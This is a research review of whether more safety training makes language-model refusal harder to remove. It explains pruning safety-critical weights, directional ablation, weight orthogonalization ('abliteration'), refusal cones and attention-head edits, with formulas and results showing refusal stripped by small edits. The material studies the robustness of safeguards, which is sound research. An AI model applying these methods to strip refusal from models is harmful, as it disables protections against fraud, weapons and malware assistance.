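# Whether more safety training spreads refusal over more weights and directions

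## How safety training works and what it means for refusal to be sparse

Safety training teaches a language model to decline harmful requests, such as requests for help with fraud. It comes after pretraining, the first phase of training, in which the model learns to predict text from a very large corpus. Researchers call the resulting behaviour refusal, and anyone who can edit a model's internals can often remove it with a small edit. Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024) destroyed refusal in Meta's Llama 2 chat models by deleting about 3% of the weights, as they report in *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*. *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* (Labunets, 2026) builds on earlier findings that subtracting a single direction from a model's internal activations has much the same effect.

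Both results suggest that refusal occupies a small part of the network. More safety training might enlarge that part and so make refusal harder to remove. Whether it does depends partly on how we define "small" and "more safety training".

### Weights, layers and the residual stream

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a probability for every possible next token. It writes an answer by choosing one token, adding it to the text and repeating the process. The standard design is the transformer, a stack of layers with the same structure.

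A model's weights are the numbers set during training. A model can have billions of them, stored in matrices inside its layers, and they stay the same from one prompt to the next. Activations are the numbers the model computes from a particular prompt using those weights, so they change with the prompt. One can therefore interfere with a model by changing either its stored weights or its activations while it runs.

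Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe how the layers fit together. The model first turns each token into a vector, its embedding. Every layer then reads the vector at that position, computes something from it and adds the result back in. After layer *l* the vector is

h(l) = h(0) + u(1) + u(2) + … + u(l),

where h(0) is the embedding and each u is what one layer added. This running sum is the residual stream. At the top of the stack a last matrix converts it into a score for each token in the vocabulary, and the scores become probabilities.

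Each layer has an attention part, which moves information between token positions, and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), which transforms the information at each position. In the MLP that Dashtbani and Dmitrienko (2026) describe in *Addition by Subtraction*, two matrices project the vector into a larger space, non-linear functions transform the two results, which are then multiplied element by element, and a third matrix projects the product back to the original size. Dashtbani and Dmitrienko call each unit of the larger space a neuron. Wei and colleagues use "neuron" for a single entry of a weight matrix, so their 3% is a share of individual weights, and the two papers' neuron counts are not comparable.

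The residual stream has hundreds of dimensions in small models and tens of thousands in large ones. OLMo-2-0425-1B-Instruct, the model Labunets studied, has 16 layers and a stream of 2,048 dimensions. A direction is a unit vector in that space, and an activation's component along it is the dot product of the two. Directions need not line up with the individual coordinates because, as Elhage and colleagues point out, rotating the whole space and the matrices with it would not change what the model does. They also note that whatever a layer adds persists until another layer deletes it. Many layers can therefore write along one direction, and their contributions add up.

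### How training teaches refusal

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) teaches by imitation. The developer collects prompts with the answers the model ought to give, and training adjusts the weights to minimise

L = −Σ log π(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁),

averaged over the dataset, where x is the prompt, yₜ is the t-th token of the target answer and π is the probability the model assigns to it. If the dataset mixes ordinary prompts and their answers with harmful prompts and refusals, the model learns to do both. It does not take many refusals. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) cites experiments by Bianchi and colleagues in which a share of around 5% was often enough for safe responses to around 95% of toxic prompts. The targets themselves tend to be short and alike: "I can't assist with that" is one of 20 templates that *Characterizing Model-Native Skills* (2026) lists for its training data.

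Preference optimisation teaches by comparison. Each training item holds one prompt and two answers, a preferred one and a rejected one, and for a harmful prompt the preferred answer can be a refusal and the rejected one the harmful content. In direct preference optimisation (DPO), the most common version in the work discussed here, the loss for one item is

L = −log σ(β log a − β log b).

Here a is the probability that the model gives the refusal, divided by the probability that a frozen reference copy gives it, and b is the same ratio for the harmful answer. The logistic function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β sets how much the comparison counts. The loss falls as the model becomes more likely to give the refusal and less likely to give the harmful answer, relative to where it began. SFT on refusals, by contrast, includes no examples of answers to avoid.

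In reinforcement learning, the model generates answers, a reward scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more probable. *RISA* (2026) traces how these methods developed. InstructGPT combined supervised demonstrations with a reward model fitted to human rankings, a method known as reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Constitutional AI replaced the human labels for harmful outputs with a written set of principles, and Safe RLHF added a separate cost model for harm. A newer variant, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, replaces the learned reward model with a rule-based checker (*OLMo-Detect*, 2026). A checker that marks mathematics answers right or wrong does not teach the model to refuse; for that, the training prompts must include harmful ones and the reward must favour declining them.

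Olmo 3, an open model family with published training data, shows how the stages fit together in practice. The counts below come from *Olmo 3* (2025), with the safety rows added up, and are for the Think version, which writes out its reasoning before it answers.

| Stage | Training items | Safety items | Safety score after the stage (7B model) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 2,268,468 | 89,642 (4.0%) | 65.8 |
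| DPO | 200,000 | 11,881 (5.9%) | 67.7 |
| Reinforcement learning | 104,869 | no safety category | 70.7 |

The reinforcement learning covers mathematics, coding, instruction following and general chat. Its algorithm samples a group of answers to each prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. It drops any group in which every answer earns the same reward. If developers added harmful prompts to this training, the model would learn nothing further from a prompt it already refused every time for equal reward.

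### Few weights, few directions, few layers

Refusal is sparse in the weights if deleting a small share of them stops the model from refusing but leaves its general ability mostly intact. The deleted weights are called safety-critical. The condition about general ability is needed because a model that is badly damaged overall also stops refusing.

It is sparse in directions if a few directions in the residual stream carry it. Labunets estimates the refusal direction as the mean activation on harmful prompts minus the mean activation on harmless ones, taken at the point where the answer begins. Directional ablation then replaces each activation h with

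h − (h · r) r,

where r is the refusal direction scaled to length one, which leaves h with no component along r. To see how many directions are in play, he subtracts the harmless mean from each harmful prompt's activation, stacks the results as the rows of a matrix and computes its stable rank, the sum of the squared singular values divided by the largest of them squared. (A singular value measures how much of a matrix lies along one of a set of perpendicular directions.) The stable rank is 1 if all the rows lie on one line, and k if they spread equally over k perpendicular directions.

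Refusal is sparse in layers if only a few layers matter. In OLMo-2-0425-1B-Instruct, Labunets got the largest drops in refusal from directions he estimated at layers 7 to 10 of the 16. This is one small model, and the result shows which layers' activations give the best estimate of the direction. Each layer adds its output to the residual stream, so some of the weights that write the direction may be in earlier layers.

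Refusal can be as sparse as possible in directions without being at all sparse in weights or layers. Suppose a model refuses whenever the first coordinate of its residual stream is at least 1. On a harmful prompt, ten layers write to that coordinate through 100 relevant weights each, and every weight contributes 0.002, for a total of 2. Someone deleting weights would have to remove 501 of the 1,000, from at least six layers, to stop refusal. Yet the stable rank is 1, and ablating the first coordinate is enough to stop refusal. Making that ablation permanent would require editing all 1,000 weights so that they can no longer write along the direction, which is called weight orthogonalization, or abliteration among practitioners.

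Only three weights matter for refusal in the second model, all in one layer. One fires on fraud, one on weapons and one on malware. Each writes the value 2 to its own coordinate, and the model refuses if any of the three coordinates reaches 1. Deleting the three weights ends refusal, but ablating one direction does not. With equal numbers of prompts on each topic, the refusal direction points equally along the three coordinates. Subtracting it turns a fraud prompt's (2, 0, 0) into roughly (1.33, −0.67, −0.67), and the first coordinate is still over the threshold. The stable rank is 3. So a finding that few weights matter does not establish that few directions do, or the reverse, and a training method could spread refusal over more weights without spreading it over more directions, or the reverse.

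### What counts as more safety training

A developer can raise the dose of safety training, meaning the amount of a given kind that a model gets, by adding examples of the same kind, running more optimisation steps on the existing examples, or adding another stage of safety training. Making the examples more varied or more adversarial changes the kind of training.

The effect of more safety examples is hard to separate from the effect of more training steps. In an early experiment with the amount of safety data for *Llama 2* (2023), Meta kept about 0.9 million helpfulness samples fixed, raised the safety data in increments from zero to about 0.1 million samples, and trained for two passes over the data, so every added safety example also added training on safety. *When Do Model Internals Help?* (2026) varied its preference data from 100 pairs to 63,094, and warns that under its fixed training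 schedules the larger sets generally involved more optimisation steps too. Isolating the effect of the number of examples would require holding the steps constant, so that a model with more examples sees each of them less often. Model size matters too, because *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that 8-billion-parameter models needed a higher proportion of safety data than 70-billion-parameter ones for comparable safety, so the same dataset can be a lighter dose for a smaller model than for a larger one.

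Counting stages is the loosest way to measure dose, because a stage may contain little or no safety data. The developers of Olmo 3 extended the reinforcement learning of their 32B Think model from 750 steps to 2,300, and its safety score rose from 68.8 to 83.6 although the data had no safety category, so something other than dose raised the score. Later stages also don't reliably increase refusal. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) measured unsafe answers across twelve 7B checkpoints of Olmo 3. On SORRY-Bench, the unsafe rate was 39.0% for the base model, 3.0% after the Instruct version's SFT and 3.9% at the end of its training. On AILuminate, the corresponding rates were 35.4%, 4.8% and 9.8%. DPO raised the unsafe rate in both the Instruct and the Think branch, but the developers' own safety score for the 7B models improved slightly at that step, so the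 direction of a change can depend on the benchmark. Labunets cautions that the released checkpoints of OLMo 2 differ in objective, data and optimisation history, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of any one stage. The same caution applies to other model families.

Variety is separate from dose. *Refusing Intent, Not Form* (2026) argues that the refusal policy a model learns depends on which examples teach it. The prompts can vary, as in the WildJailbreak dataset, which rewrites harmful and harmless requests with tricks that people have used to get round refusal. The answers can vary too, as with the 20 refusal templates. Meta did the opposite for Llama 3 and held all new safety data to a single guideline on tone. Real training runs mix variety with dose. WildJailbreak supplied 41,100 of the 89,642 safety items in the Olmo 3 SFT data, and a developer who doubled the safety data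 by adding such a source would have changed both variety and dose.

### Three predictions about a larger dose

One possibility is that more safety training spreads refusal over more weights, layers and directions, which would raise the stable rank. Someone with the weights of an open model would then have to delete more of them, or ablate more directions, to reduce refusal by the same amount, and would probably lose more of the model's general ability. Residual refusal, the share of harmful prompts the model still refuses after an edit of a given size, would increase with the amount of safety training.

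More safety training might instead concentrate refusal further, if each step strengthens the mechanism that already works best and the alternatives weaken. The model would then refuse more reliably in ordinary use, but someone with access to its weights could remove refusal with a smaller edit. Its refusal delta, the fall in refusal rate that an ablation causes, would grow. A developer who tested only with prompts would see the improvement but not the added vulnerability.

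The last possibility is that the weights and directions that produce refusal are settled early, and further training only makes refusal stronger. Extra strength doesn't protect against directional ablation, which removes the whole component along a direction, whatever its size. If every weight in the first invented model wrote ten times as much to the one coordinate, ablating that coordinate would still end refusal. But ending refusal by deleting weights would take 951 of the 1,000 instead of 501, even though the same weights, layers and direction were involved. A rise in the number of deletions needed is therefore weak evidence of spreading unless the stable rank or the number of layers involved also rises.

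These predictions concern people who can edit a model. With an open model, that includes anyone who downloads it, and Labunets also counts insiders, thieves and sufficiently capable adversaries. They can retrain the model too, and spreading refusal more widely may not stop them. Dashtbani and Dmitrienko, who try to spread refusal deliberately, exclude adversarial fine-tuning from their threat model, and Wei and colleagues found that freezing the safety-critical weights protected against only very light fine-tuning.

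## How few weights safety depends on

To test whether more safety training spreads refusal over more weights, researchers need a way to count the weights that refusal uses. Most discussions start from the 3% that Wei and colleagues reported for Llama 2. Counting is difficult because refusal depends on general abilities. To decline a request for five steps to commit fraud, a model has to parse the request, recognize that it concerns a crime and write a suitable reply. Wei and colleagues therefore had to separate the safety-critical weights from those used for general tasks such as parsing.

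### Two importance scores

They scored each weight on two datasets. The safety data paired harmful requests with refusals, and the utility data paired ordinary instructions with helpful answers. Both scoring methods come from research on pruning, which shrinks a network by deleting weights it doesn't need.

The SNIP score estimates how much a weight matters to L, the same loss that supervised fine-tuning minimises. A weight w scores

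SNIP(w) = |w × ∂L/∂w|,

averaged over the dataset. The derivative ∂L/∂w is the rate at which the loss changes with w. Deleting the weight moves it from w to 0, so the product approximates the size of the resulting change in the loss. The approximation treats the loss as a straight line and takes one weight at a time, which makes it less reliable when many weights go at once. Because of the absolute value, a high score on the safety data can belong to a weight that supports refusal or to one that works against it.

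The Wanda score needs no derivative. Each weight multiplies one input to its layer, and

Wanda(w) = |w| × ‖a‖,

where a lists the values of that input over all the response tokens in the dataset and ‖a‖ is the length of that list as a vector. A weight of 2 on an input of length 3 scores 6. Wanda measures how far the layer's immediate output would move, whether or not the movement affects the final answer. For the main experiment on weights, Wei and colleagues used SNIP, which had done slightly better in their early trials.

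### Subtracting what general ability needs

A high safety score isn't enough to make a weight safety-critical, because the weight may also matter for general ability. When Wei and colleagues deleted the top-scoring weights from the 7B Llama 2 chat model, it stopped refusing, but its average accuracy on six standard tests fell from 0.58 to about 0.35. Guessing would score about 0.38, since three of the tests offer two options and three offer four.

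Their remedy was to rank the weights in each row of a matrix by both scores, take the top q% for safety and drop any that are also in the top p% for utility:

S(p, q) = S_safety(q) − S_utility(p).

An invented row of six weights shows what the subtraction does.

| Weight | Value | Derivative, safety data | Safety score | Derivative, utility data | Utility score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 2.0 | 0.45 | 0.90 | −0.40 | 0.80 |
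| b | −0.5 | 1.40 | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| c | 1.0 | −0.60 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| d | 0.1 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 3.00 | 0.30 |
| e | −1.5 | 0.02 | 0.03 | −0.40 | 0.60 |
| f | 0.4 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.02 |

The top half by safety score is a, b and c. The top half by utility score is a, c and e. Removing the second set from the first leaves only b, and deleting b changes the loss on refusals by an estimated 0.70 and the loss on ordinary answers by 0.05. Deleting a, b and c together could change the loss on ordinary answers by as much as 1.35. So one weight in six counts as safety-critical, although refusal also depends on a and c. The count also depends on the cut-offs. If we protect only the top two utility weights, a and e, then both b and c count as safety-critical.

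The low-rank version applies the same idea to directions. A weight matrix W turns a vector of inputs into a vector of outputs. Wei and colleagues collect the inputs X that reach the matrix while the model produces refusals, compute the outputs WX and take their singular value decomposition, which sorts the output directions by how much of the output lies along each. If the columns of U are the leading directions, Π = UUᵀ projects onto them, and ΠW is the part of the matrix that writes there. Each direction counts as one rank, and a matrix in the 7B model has up to 4,096. With Πs from the safety data and Πu from the utility data, the part to remove is

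ΔW = (I − Πu) Πs W,

where I is the identity matrix. This is whatever the matrix writes along its main safety directions, less the portion that lies along its main utility directions. Suppose a matrix has two outputs, its main safety direction is (0.6, 0.8) and its main utility direction is (1, 0). When the matrix writes (0.6, 0.8), the edit takes away (0, 0.8) and leaves the 0.6, because that portion lies along the utility direction.

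### What removal did to Llama 2

Wei and colleagues then removed the selected weights or ranks and tested the models on 100 harmful requests. The table gives some of their results, converted to residual refusal. An adversarial suffix is a string of text optimised to defeat refusal.

| Model | Removed | Residual refusal, ordinary prompts | Residual refusal, adversarial suffix | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
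| 7B | 0.86% of weights | 94% | 3% | 0.58 |
| 7B | 2.41% of weights | 8% | 3% | 0.51 |
| 7B | at most 6 of 4,096 ranks | 29% | 3% | 0.59 |
| 13B | 0.66% of weights | 70% | 18% | 0.60 |
| 13B | 1.72% of weights | 4% | 2% | 0.54 |
| 13B | at most 120 of 5,120 ranks | 9% | 0% | 0.52 |

The well-known figures of 3% of weights and 2.5% of ranks are ceilings that Wei and colleagues set on their search, and some edits well below them worked. In the 7B model, removing at most six ranks from each matrix reduced refusal about as much as removing up to 96. (Six ranks in every matrix is still a great many in total, and it does not mean six directions in the residual stream.)

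How much general ability survived depended on the edit. A fall in accuracy from 0.58 to 0.51 removes about a third of the model's margin over guessing. The rank edits to the 7B model barely reduced accuracy. On the 13B model, the rank edits that kept accuracy at 0.60 or above left residual refusal between 59% and 70%, and the one that cut residual refusal to 9% also cut accuracy to 0.52.

Deleting a small share of the weights did damage that barely showed on plain harmful requests. With 0.86% of its weights gone, the 7B model still refused 94% of these requests, but only 3% when they included a suffix. The 13B model refused every request with a suffix before the edit and 18% after losing 0.66% of its weights. For all of these numbers, Wei and colleagues counted any reply without a refusal phrase as a successful attack, even if it was incoherent text from a damaged model.

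Wei and colleagues also tried the reverse experiment, freezing the weights that matter most for safety while fine-tuning the rest on harmless instructions. After 10 training examples, the 7B model refused 47% of harmful requests with nothing frozen, 48% with 9.6% of the weights frozen (more than three times the safety-critical share), and 77% with 67% frozen. After 100 examples, it refused 6% with nothing frozen and 11% with 67% frozen. They suggest that fine-tuning creates new routes around the original safety mechanism, which would explain why protecting it does so little.

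Other studies found that freezing a safety region did preserve refusal during fine-tuning. *Can LLM Safety Be Ensured by Constraining Parameter Regions?* (Li, Su and colleagues, 2026) cites two, including *Safety Layers in Aligned Large Language Models* (2024), which froze whole layers. The studies that disagree froze different parts of the model, so their results may not directly contradict each other.

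### Sparsity as a measure of brittleness

Wei and colleagues propose that the share of safety-critical weights or ranks could measure how brittle a model's safety is. This measurement could complement red-teaming, in which testers attack a model with prompts but find only the failures they think to look for. Wei and colleagues tested only the Llama 2 chat models because few strongly safety-trained models with public weights existed at the time. They did not compare models that differed only in the amount of safety training.

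Suppose we take two versions of a model, one with more safety training, and delete weights from each until it answers some harmful requests. The percentages deleted are comparable only if both models have lost the same amount of refusal and kept the same amount of general ability. In the 7B model, deleting 0.86% of weights is enough if we test refusal with an adversarial suffix, but more than 2% is needed if we test it with ordinary prompts. General ability matters because a looser limit on damage lets the search delete weights that refusal shares with other tasks.

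Model size can also affect the comparison. The 13B model in the table lost nearly all refusal when 1.72% of its weights were removed, and the 7B model when 2.41% were, so the larger model looks more brittle by percentage. But the larger model lost more weights in total, roughly 220 million compared with 170 million for the smaller one. Comparing two versions of the same model avoids this problem.

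The data used for scoring can also change which weights are selected. Li and colleagues scored each model on ten safety datasets in turn, then divided the number of weights selected with all ten by the number selected with at least one. A ratio of 1 would mean ten identical sets. Across four models, the ratio was between 0.28 and 0.46 with SNIP and between 0.55 and 0.72 with Wanda. After they subtracted the utility weights, it fell to between 0.15 and 0.26 for SNIP and between 0.25 and 0.37 for Wanda. This is a strict test, because a weight selected with nine datasets but not the tenth counts as a disagreement. Ten random selections of a few percent would share almost no weights, so the datasets do have a core of safety weights in common. But subtracting the utility weights, which is supposed to isolate safety, also makes the selection depend more on the data. When each dataset covered one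 kind of harm, the sets of weights overlapped more for datasets with more similar content (correlations of 0.51 to 0.77). Scoring two models on different harmful requests could therefore produce a difference that has nothing to do with their training.

The scoring rule makes an even larger difference. Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, kept the sign of the SNIP score to distinguish weights that hold back harmful answers from weights that help produce them. Deleting the weights that hold back harmful answers reduced refusal about as much as the 2024 method did, but the 2024 method removed about 2,600 times as many weights and did somewhat more damage to general ability. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the two sets of weights overlapped by 0.02%.

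Deleting either of two almost entirely different sets of weights, then, can be enough to break refusal in the same model, so neither set reliably backs up the other. Additional training could involve more weights in refusal, but that makes refusal harder to remove only if the new weights can substitute for the ones an attacker deletes. A better scoring rule may always find a smaller set, so a single percentage is best read as an upper limit on how much an attacker has to delete. Comparing two models by their whole curves of refusal and utility against the share of weights removed, with the same scoring rule for both, would be more informative. Orgad and colleagues draw such curves for the production of harmful answers, including a comparison of successive training stages.

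### Neurons, heads and layers

Other studies look for safety in units larger than single weights, so their percentages are not interchangeable with the 3%. In the 7B Llama 2 model, an MLP neuron has 3 × 4,096 = 12,288 weights. One of the model's 1,024 attention heads (the parallel units that make up the attention part of each layer) has about 2.1 million, and one of its 32 layers has about 200 million. Three percent of the model's weights is about as many as there are in 16,000 neurons, 90 heads or a single layer. But the weights that Wei and colleagues deleted are scattered over all the layers, so deleting them is very different from deleting one whole layer.

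Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024) report in *Finding Safety Neurons in Large Language Models* that intervening on the activations of about 5% of neurons restored 90% of safety performance. This is evidence about which neurons are sufficient for safety, whereas deleting neurons shows which are necessary, and the two shares may differ. Chen and colleagues also found that many of the neurons that matter most for safety also matter for helpfulness, but with different activation patterns. In the work that Dashtbani and Dmitrienko review, attacks remove refusal by deleting a few thousand neurons, with little effect on general ability. Kazemi, Chegini and Safi (2026) claim in *A Single Neuron Is Sufficient to Bypass Safety Alignment* that suppressing one neuron can be enough, in seven models of 1.7 to 70 billion parameters.

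The evidence on attention heads conflicts. *On the Role of Attention Heads in Large Language Model Safety* (2024) found that disabling a few selected heads made Llama-2-7b-chat and Vicuna-7b-v1.5 much easier to attack, with little loss of helpfulness. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just A Few Attention Heads* (2025) reached a similar conclusion after ranking heads by their contribution along the refusal direction. But in *Attention Is Where You Attack* (2026), disabling up to 20 supposed safety heads turned at most one refusal per model into an answer, out of 39 in a Mistral model, 49 in a Llama 3 model and 50 in a Gemma model. That study picked heads by how much attention they give to safety instructions in the prompt, which may explain the difference, because a head can process safety-related text without being necessary for refusal.

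Wei and colleagues had run into the same problem. A simple classifier using a single head's activations could tell harmful from harmless instructions with over 95% accuracy for about half of the 1,024 heads, yet deleting the most accurate heads was less effective than deleting weights chosen by subtraction. Information about harm is spread widely through the model, so finding it in a component is only weak evidence that refusal depends on that component.

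*Spot Risks Before Speaking! Unraveling Safety Attention Heads in Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) reports that in models that take images as well as text, disabling 32 attention heads weakened safety and disabling 64 severely reduced general ability. Reasoning models seem to contain heads that suppress refusal. *Refusal Falls off a Cliff* (2025) found that disabling 3% of the heads it identified as suppressors cut the rate of harmful outputs to below 10%, so disabling parts of a model can also increase refusal.

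At the coarsest level, the *Safety Layers* study locates the recognition of malicious requests in a continuous band of middle layers. It compares the vectors that harmful and harmless prompts produce at each layer. At the last position, these vectors start out the same because the prompt template always ends with the same token, and then they diverge. *Understanding and Mitigating Over-refusal for Large Language Models via Representation Intervention* (2025) found the same widening from the middle layers onwards in every aligned model it examined. Li and colleagues reproduced this part of the finding with ten datasets, but they could not reproduce the next step, which sets the exact boundaries of the band by scaling layers and watching for excessive refusals. Their tests on three datasets gave no consistent set of layers. The evidence therefore supports a rough middle band better than any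 particular list of layers.

Orgad and colleagues also traced refusal to a short run of consecutive layers. The ability to produce harmful answers once refusal is removed was spread over more layers, although it depended on only about 0.0005% to 0.001% of the weights. Unlike deleting the refusal weights, deleting these weights makes a model less able to produce harmful content and tends to make it refuse more.

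### Whether safety has a region of its own

All of these studies look for components that refusal needs. In *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct*, Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025) ask the more demanding question of whether any subspace of the weights, meaning a set of directions in which the weights can change, affects only safety. They used five Llama and Qwen models of 1 to 7 billion parameters. To get a candidate subspace, they subtracted the base model's weights from those of its aligned version, took the singular value decomposition of the difference and kept the leading directions. They did the same with base models they had fine-tuned only on safe responses.

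If these directions were specific to safety, harmful training should move the weights along them more than harmless training does. Ponkshe and colleagues fine-tuned the models on mathematics problems and, separately, on harmful answers. For each resulting weight change Δ they computed the share that falls inside the candidate subspace,

‖PΔ‖² / ‖Δ‖²,

where P projects onto the subspace and ‖·‖² is the sum of the squared entries. The share was the same for both kinds of training, and no larger than for random subspaces of equal size. The directions were not ordinary, though. When Ponkshe and colleagues kept only the part of the change inside the subspace, the mathematics update improved mathematics more than an equally large random part of it did, and the harmful update did more harm. The leading directions of alignment seem to be ones in which any change has a large effect on behaviour.

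In a second experiment, Ponkshe and colleagues tried to use the subspace as a filter. They fine-tuned on mathematics data with 20% harmful examples mixed in, then removed the part of the update that lay in the candidate subspace. Harmfulness fell about as fast as it did when they removed random directions, and mathematics accuracy fell faster. They also measured how much the leading directions of different updates overlap, on a scale from 0 (perpendicular subspaces) to 1 (identical subspaces, or one inside the other). Alignment and harmful fine-tuning push safety in opposite directions, so if safety had its own subspace, these two updates should overlap most. The largest overlap was instead between harmful fine-tuning and mathematics. The results were similar layer by layer and in a model whose only safety training was DPO.

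The 3% figure can still be right even if most of what refusal uses is shared, because Wei and colleagues claim that some weights are necessary for refusal and nearly dispensable for six tests of general ability. In the invented row of weights, refusal depended most on a, which ordinary answers also needed, but deleting b was still enough to disrupt refusal. Wei and colleagues' own control also suggests sharing, since deleting the top safety weights without the subtraction wrecked the model. So do the neurons that Chen and colleagues found to serve both safety and helpfulness.

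The two studies also selected their candidates differently. Ponkshe and colleagues ranked directions by how much alignment had changed the weights along them, but alignment training changes more than refusal. They did not subtract the directions needed for general ability, the step that made the 2024 edits selective. Their smallest candidate contained 1% of the available directions, about 40 for a matrix with 4,096, while an edit of six ranks removed most refusal from the 7B Llama 2 model. A handful of safety-specific directions could go unnoticed in a set of 40. The evidence against a separable subspace is therefore good for the large subspaces that defences have tried to protect, but weaker for very small ones.

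Together, the two findings put defenders at a disadvantage. An attacker can break refusal by removing just one small set of weights, but a defender who wants to preserve refusal through later fine-tuning would have to protect everything it relies on, much of which the fine-tuning has to change.

In their last test, Ponkshe and colleagues recorded the residual stream for 5,000 prompts from each of several harmful and harmless datasets and compared the leading directions of these activations. The directions from two harmful datasets did not always overlap more with each other than with those from a harmless dataset, and Ponkshe and colleagues conclude that activations contain no distinct safety subspace either. A single refusal direction could still exist despite this result, because their measure gives priority to the directions that account for most of the activations' overall size, and those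 reflect topic, style and much else. A direction along which harmful and harmless prompts differ consistently could account for little of that size and still control whether the model refuses.

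## How many directions carry refusal

To find a direction that controls refusal, researchers compare prompts that a model refuses with prompts that it answers, then remove a candidate direction and check whether the model still refuses. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) found one such direction in each of 13 chat models. Later studies reported several directions, or families of them, including in some of the same models, but much of the disagreement arises because the studies count different things.

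### Finding a direction and removing it

The usual estimate of a model's refusal direction is the difference-in-means vector r = μ − ν, where μ is the mean activation on harmful prompts and ν the mean on harmless ones. Averaging cancels most of what varies from prompt to prompt and keeps what separates the two sets. Arditi and colleagues computed a candidate vector for each layer and each token position after the user's instruction. They kept the one whose removal suppressed refusal most, considering only candidates that induced refusal when added to harmless prompts and whose removal left the answers to those prompts nearly unchanged.

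Directional ablation then removes the component r(rᵀh), with r scaled to length one, from the activation h at every layer and position. Weight orthogonalization has the same effect without touching the activations. For every matrix W that writes to the residual stream, it substitutes

W′ = W − r rᵀW.

The edit subtracts from each column of W the part that lies along r. With r = (0.6, 0.8), the column (2, 1) has a component of 2 along r and becomes (0.8, −0.6), which is perpendicular to r.

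To see why the two operations are equivalent, let h be the stream just before a matrix writes to it and t the matrix's input. The stream becomes h + Wt, and ablating it gives

(h + Wt) − r rᵀ(h + Wt) = (h − r rᵀh) + (W − r rᵀW)t.

If ablation has already removed r from everything written earlier, h has no component along r, so the first bracket is h and the right-hand side is h + W′t, exactly what the edited matrix would have produced. The argument starts at the embedding and repeats for each matrix up the stack. It holds as long as the edit covers everything that writes to the stream, including any constant terms. The edit reduces each matrix's rank by at most one. It removes the same direction from every matrix, whereas Wei and colleagues chose separate directions for each matrix in their rank edits.

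### One direction in thirteen models

The 13 models had 1.8 to 72 billion parameters and came from the Qwen, Yi, Gemma, Llama 2 and Llama 3 families. Unedited, they refused nearly all of 100 harmful instructions, and ablation made them answer many of these. Adding the direction made models refuse harmless requests. Gemma 7B, for example, declined to list the health benefits of yoga, saying yoga could be dangerous. Ablation reduced general ability by less than 1% on average, though Qwen 7B dropped from 48.1 to 41.8 on a mathematics test. Scores on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, fell in every model, by 1.0 to 5.9 points.

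The edit worked much better on some models than on others. Arditi and colleagues measured the share of 159 harmful requests that six of the edited models each complied with. They tested each model with and without its default system prompt, the instruction a developer places before the user's message.

| Edited model | Complied, with system prompt | Complied, without |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 22.6% | 79.9% |
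| Llama 2 13B | 6.9% | 61.0% |
| Llama 2 70B | 4.4% | 62.9% |
| Qwen 7B | 79.2% | 74.8% |
| Qwen 14B | 84.3% | 74.8% |
| Qwen 72B | 78.0% | 79.2% |

Llama 2's system prompt tells the model to avoid harmful content, while Qwen's only calls it a helpful assistant. This difference in wording doesn't explain the gap, because giving Llama 2's prompt to the edited Qwen models reduced compliance only from 79.2% to 75.5% in the 7B model and from 84.3% to 78.0% in the 14B. Across twelve system prompts, the edited Llama 2 7B complied with an average of 30.0% of requests, with a standard deviation of 23.3 points, while the edited Qwen 7B averaged 76.7%, with a standard deviation of 5.9 points. Either Llama 2 has another refusal mechanism that depends on instructions in the prompt, or the estimated direction fits less well when a system prompt is present. Someone who has the weights can leave out the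 system prompt, so the last column better shows how well the model is protected against them.

Adding the direction also had uneven effects. Arditi and colleagues found that the log-odds of the model's first word beginning a refusal of a harmless prompt averaged 7.7 in Llama 3 8B (near certainty) but only 0.1 in Llama 3 70B (close to even odds). They describe their work as an existence proof, say their extraction method is probably not optimal, and caution that the direction could represent "harm" or "danger" instead of refusal. According to *Minionese* (2026), Zhao and colleagues later separated harmfulness from refusal by extracting a harmfulness direction at the instruction and a refusal direction at the tokens after it. They found that some jailbreaks suppress refusal while the harmfulness signal remains.

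### Many directions that each control refusal

Averaging is not the only way to find a direction. Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, started from a random vector and adjusted it by gradient descent towards three goals. The model should answer harmful prompts when the vector is ablated, refuse harmless prompts when it is added, and otherwise treat harmless prompts as before. They then extended the search to sets of perpendicular vectors b₁ … bₙ for which every mixture

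λ₁b₁ + … + λₙbₙ, with no λ below zero,

controls refusal in the same way. Such a set of mixtures is a refusal cone.

They found cones of up to five dimensions in all the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 models they tested. To check a cone, they sampled 256 directions from it and ablated each one separately. As the number of dimensions grew, ablating the least effective direction suppressed refusal less, and this decline was faster in small models. This may be because small models have less room for a cone, since the residual stream has 1,536 dimensions in the 1.5B Qwen model and 5,120 in the 14B.

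Removing a single direction can be enough to stop refusal even when the refusal cone has five dimensions. Suppose harmful prompts always produce (1, 1) in two coordinates of a model's activations, harmless prompts produce (0, 0), and the model refuses when the sum exceeds 1.5. Ablating the first coordinate leaves (0, 1), whose sum is 1, so the model stops refusing. Ablating the second coordinate, or any direction between the two, also works. Adding a vector of length 2 along any of these directions to a harmless prompt's activations raises the sum to at least 2, so the model refuses. The model therefore has a two-dimensional refusal cone, even though its harmful activations all lie on one line and a single ablation is enough to stop refusal.

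In real models, later layers compute their outputs from the outputs of earlier layers, so ablating one direction can affect another even when the two are perpendicular. Wollschläger and colleagues found a refusal direction perpendicular to the difference-in-means direction, and ablating either one weakened the other in later layers. They proposed a stricter test of independence than perpendicularity, based on cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones. Two directions are representationally independent if ablating either one leaves the activations' cosine similarity with the other unchanged at every layer.

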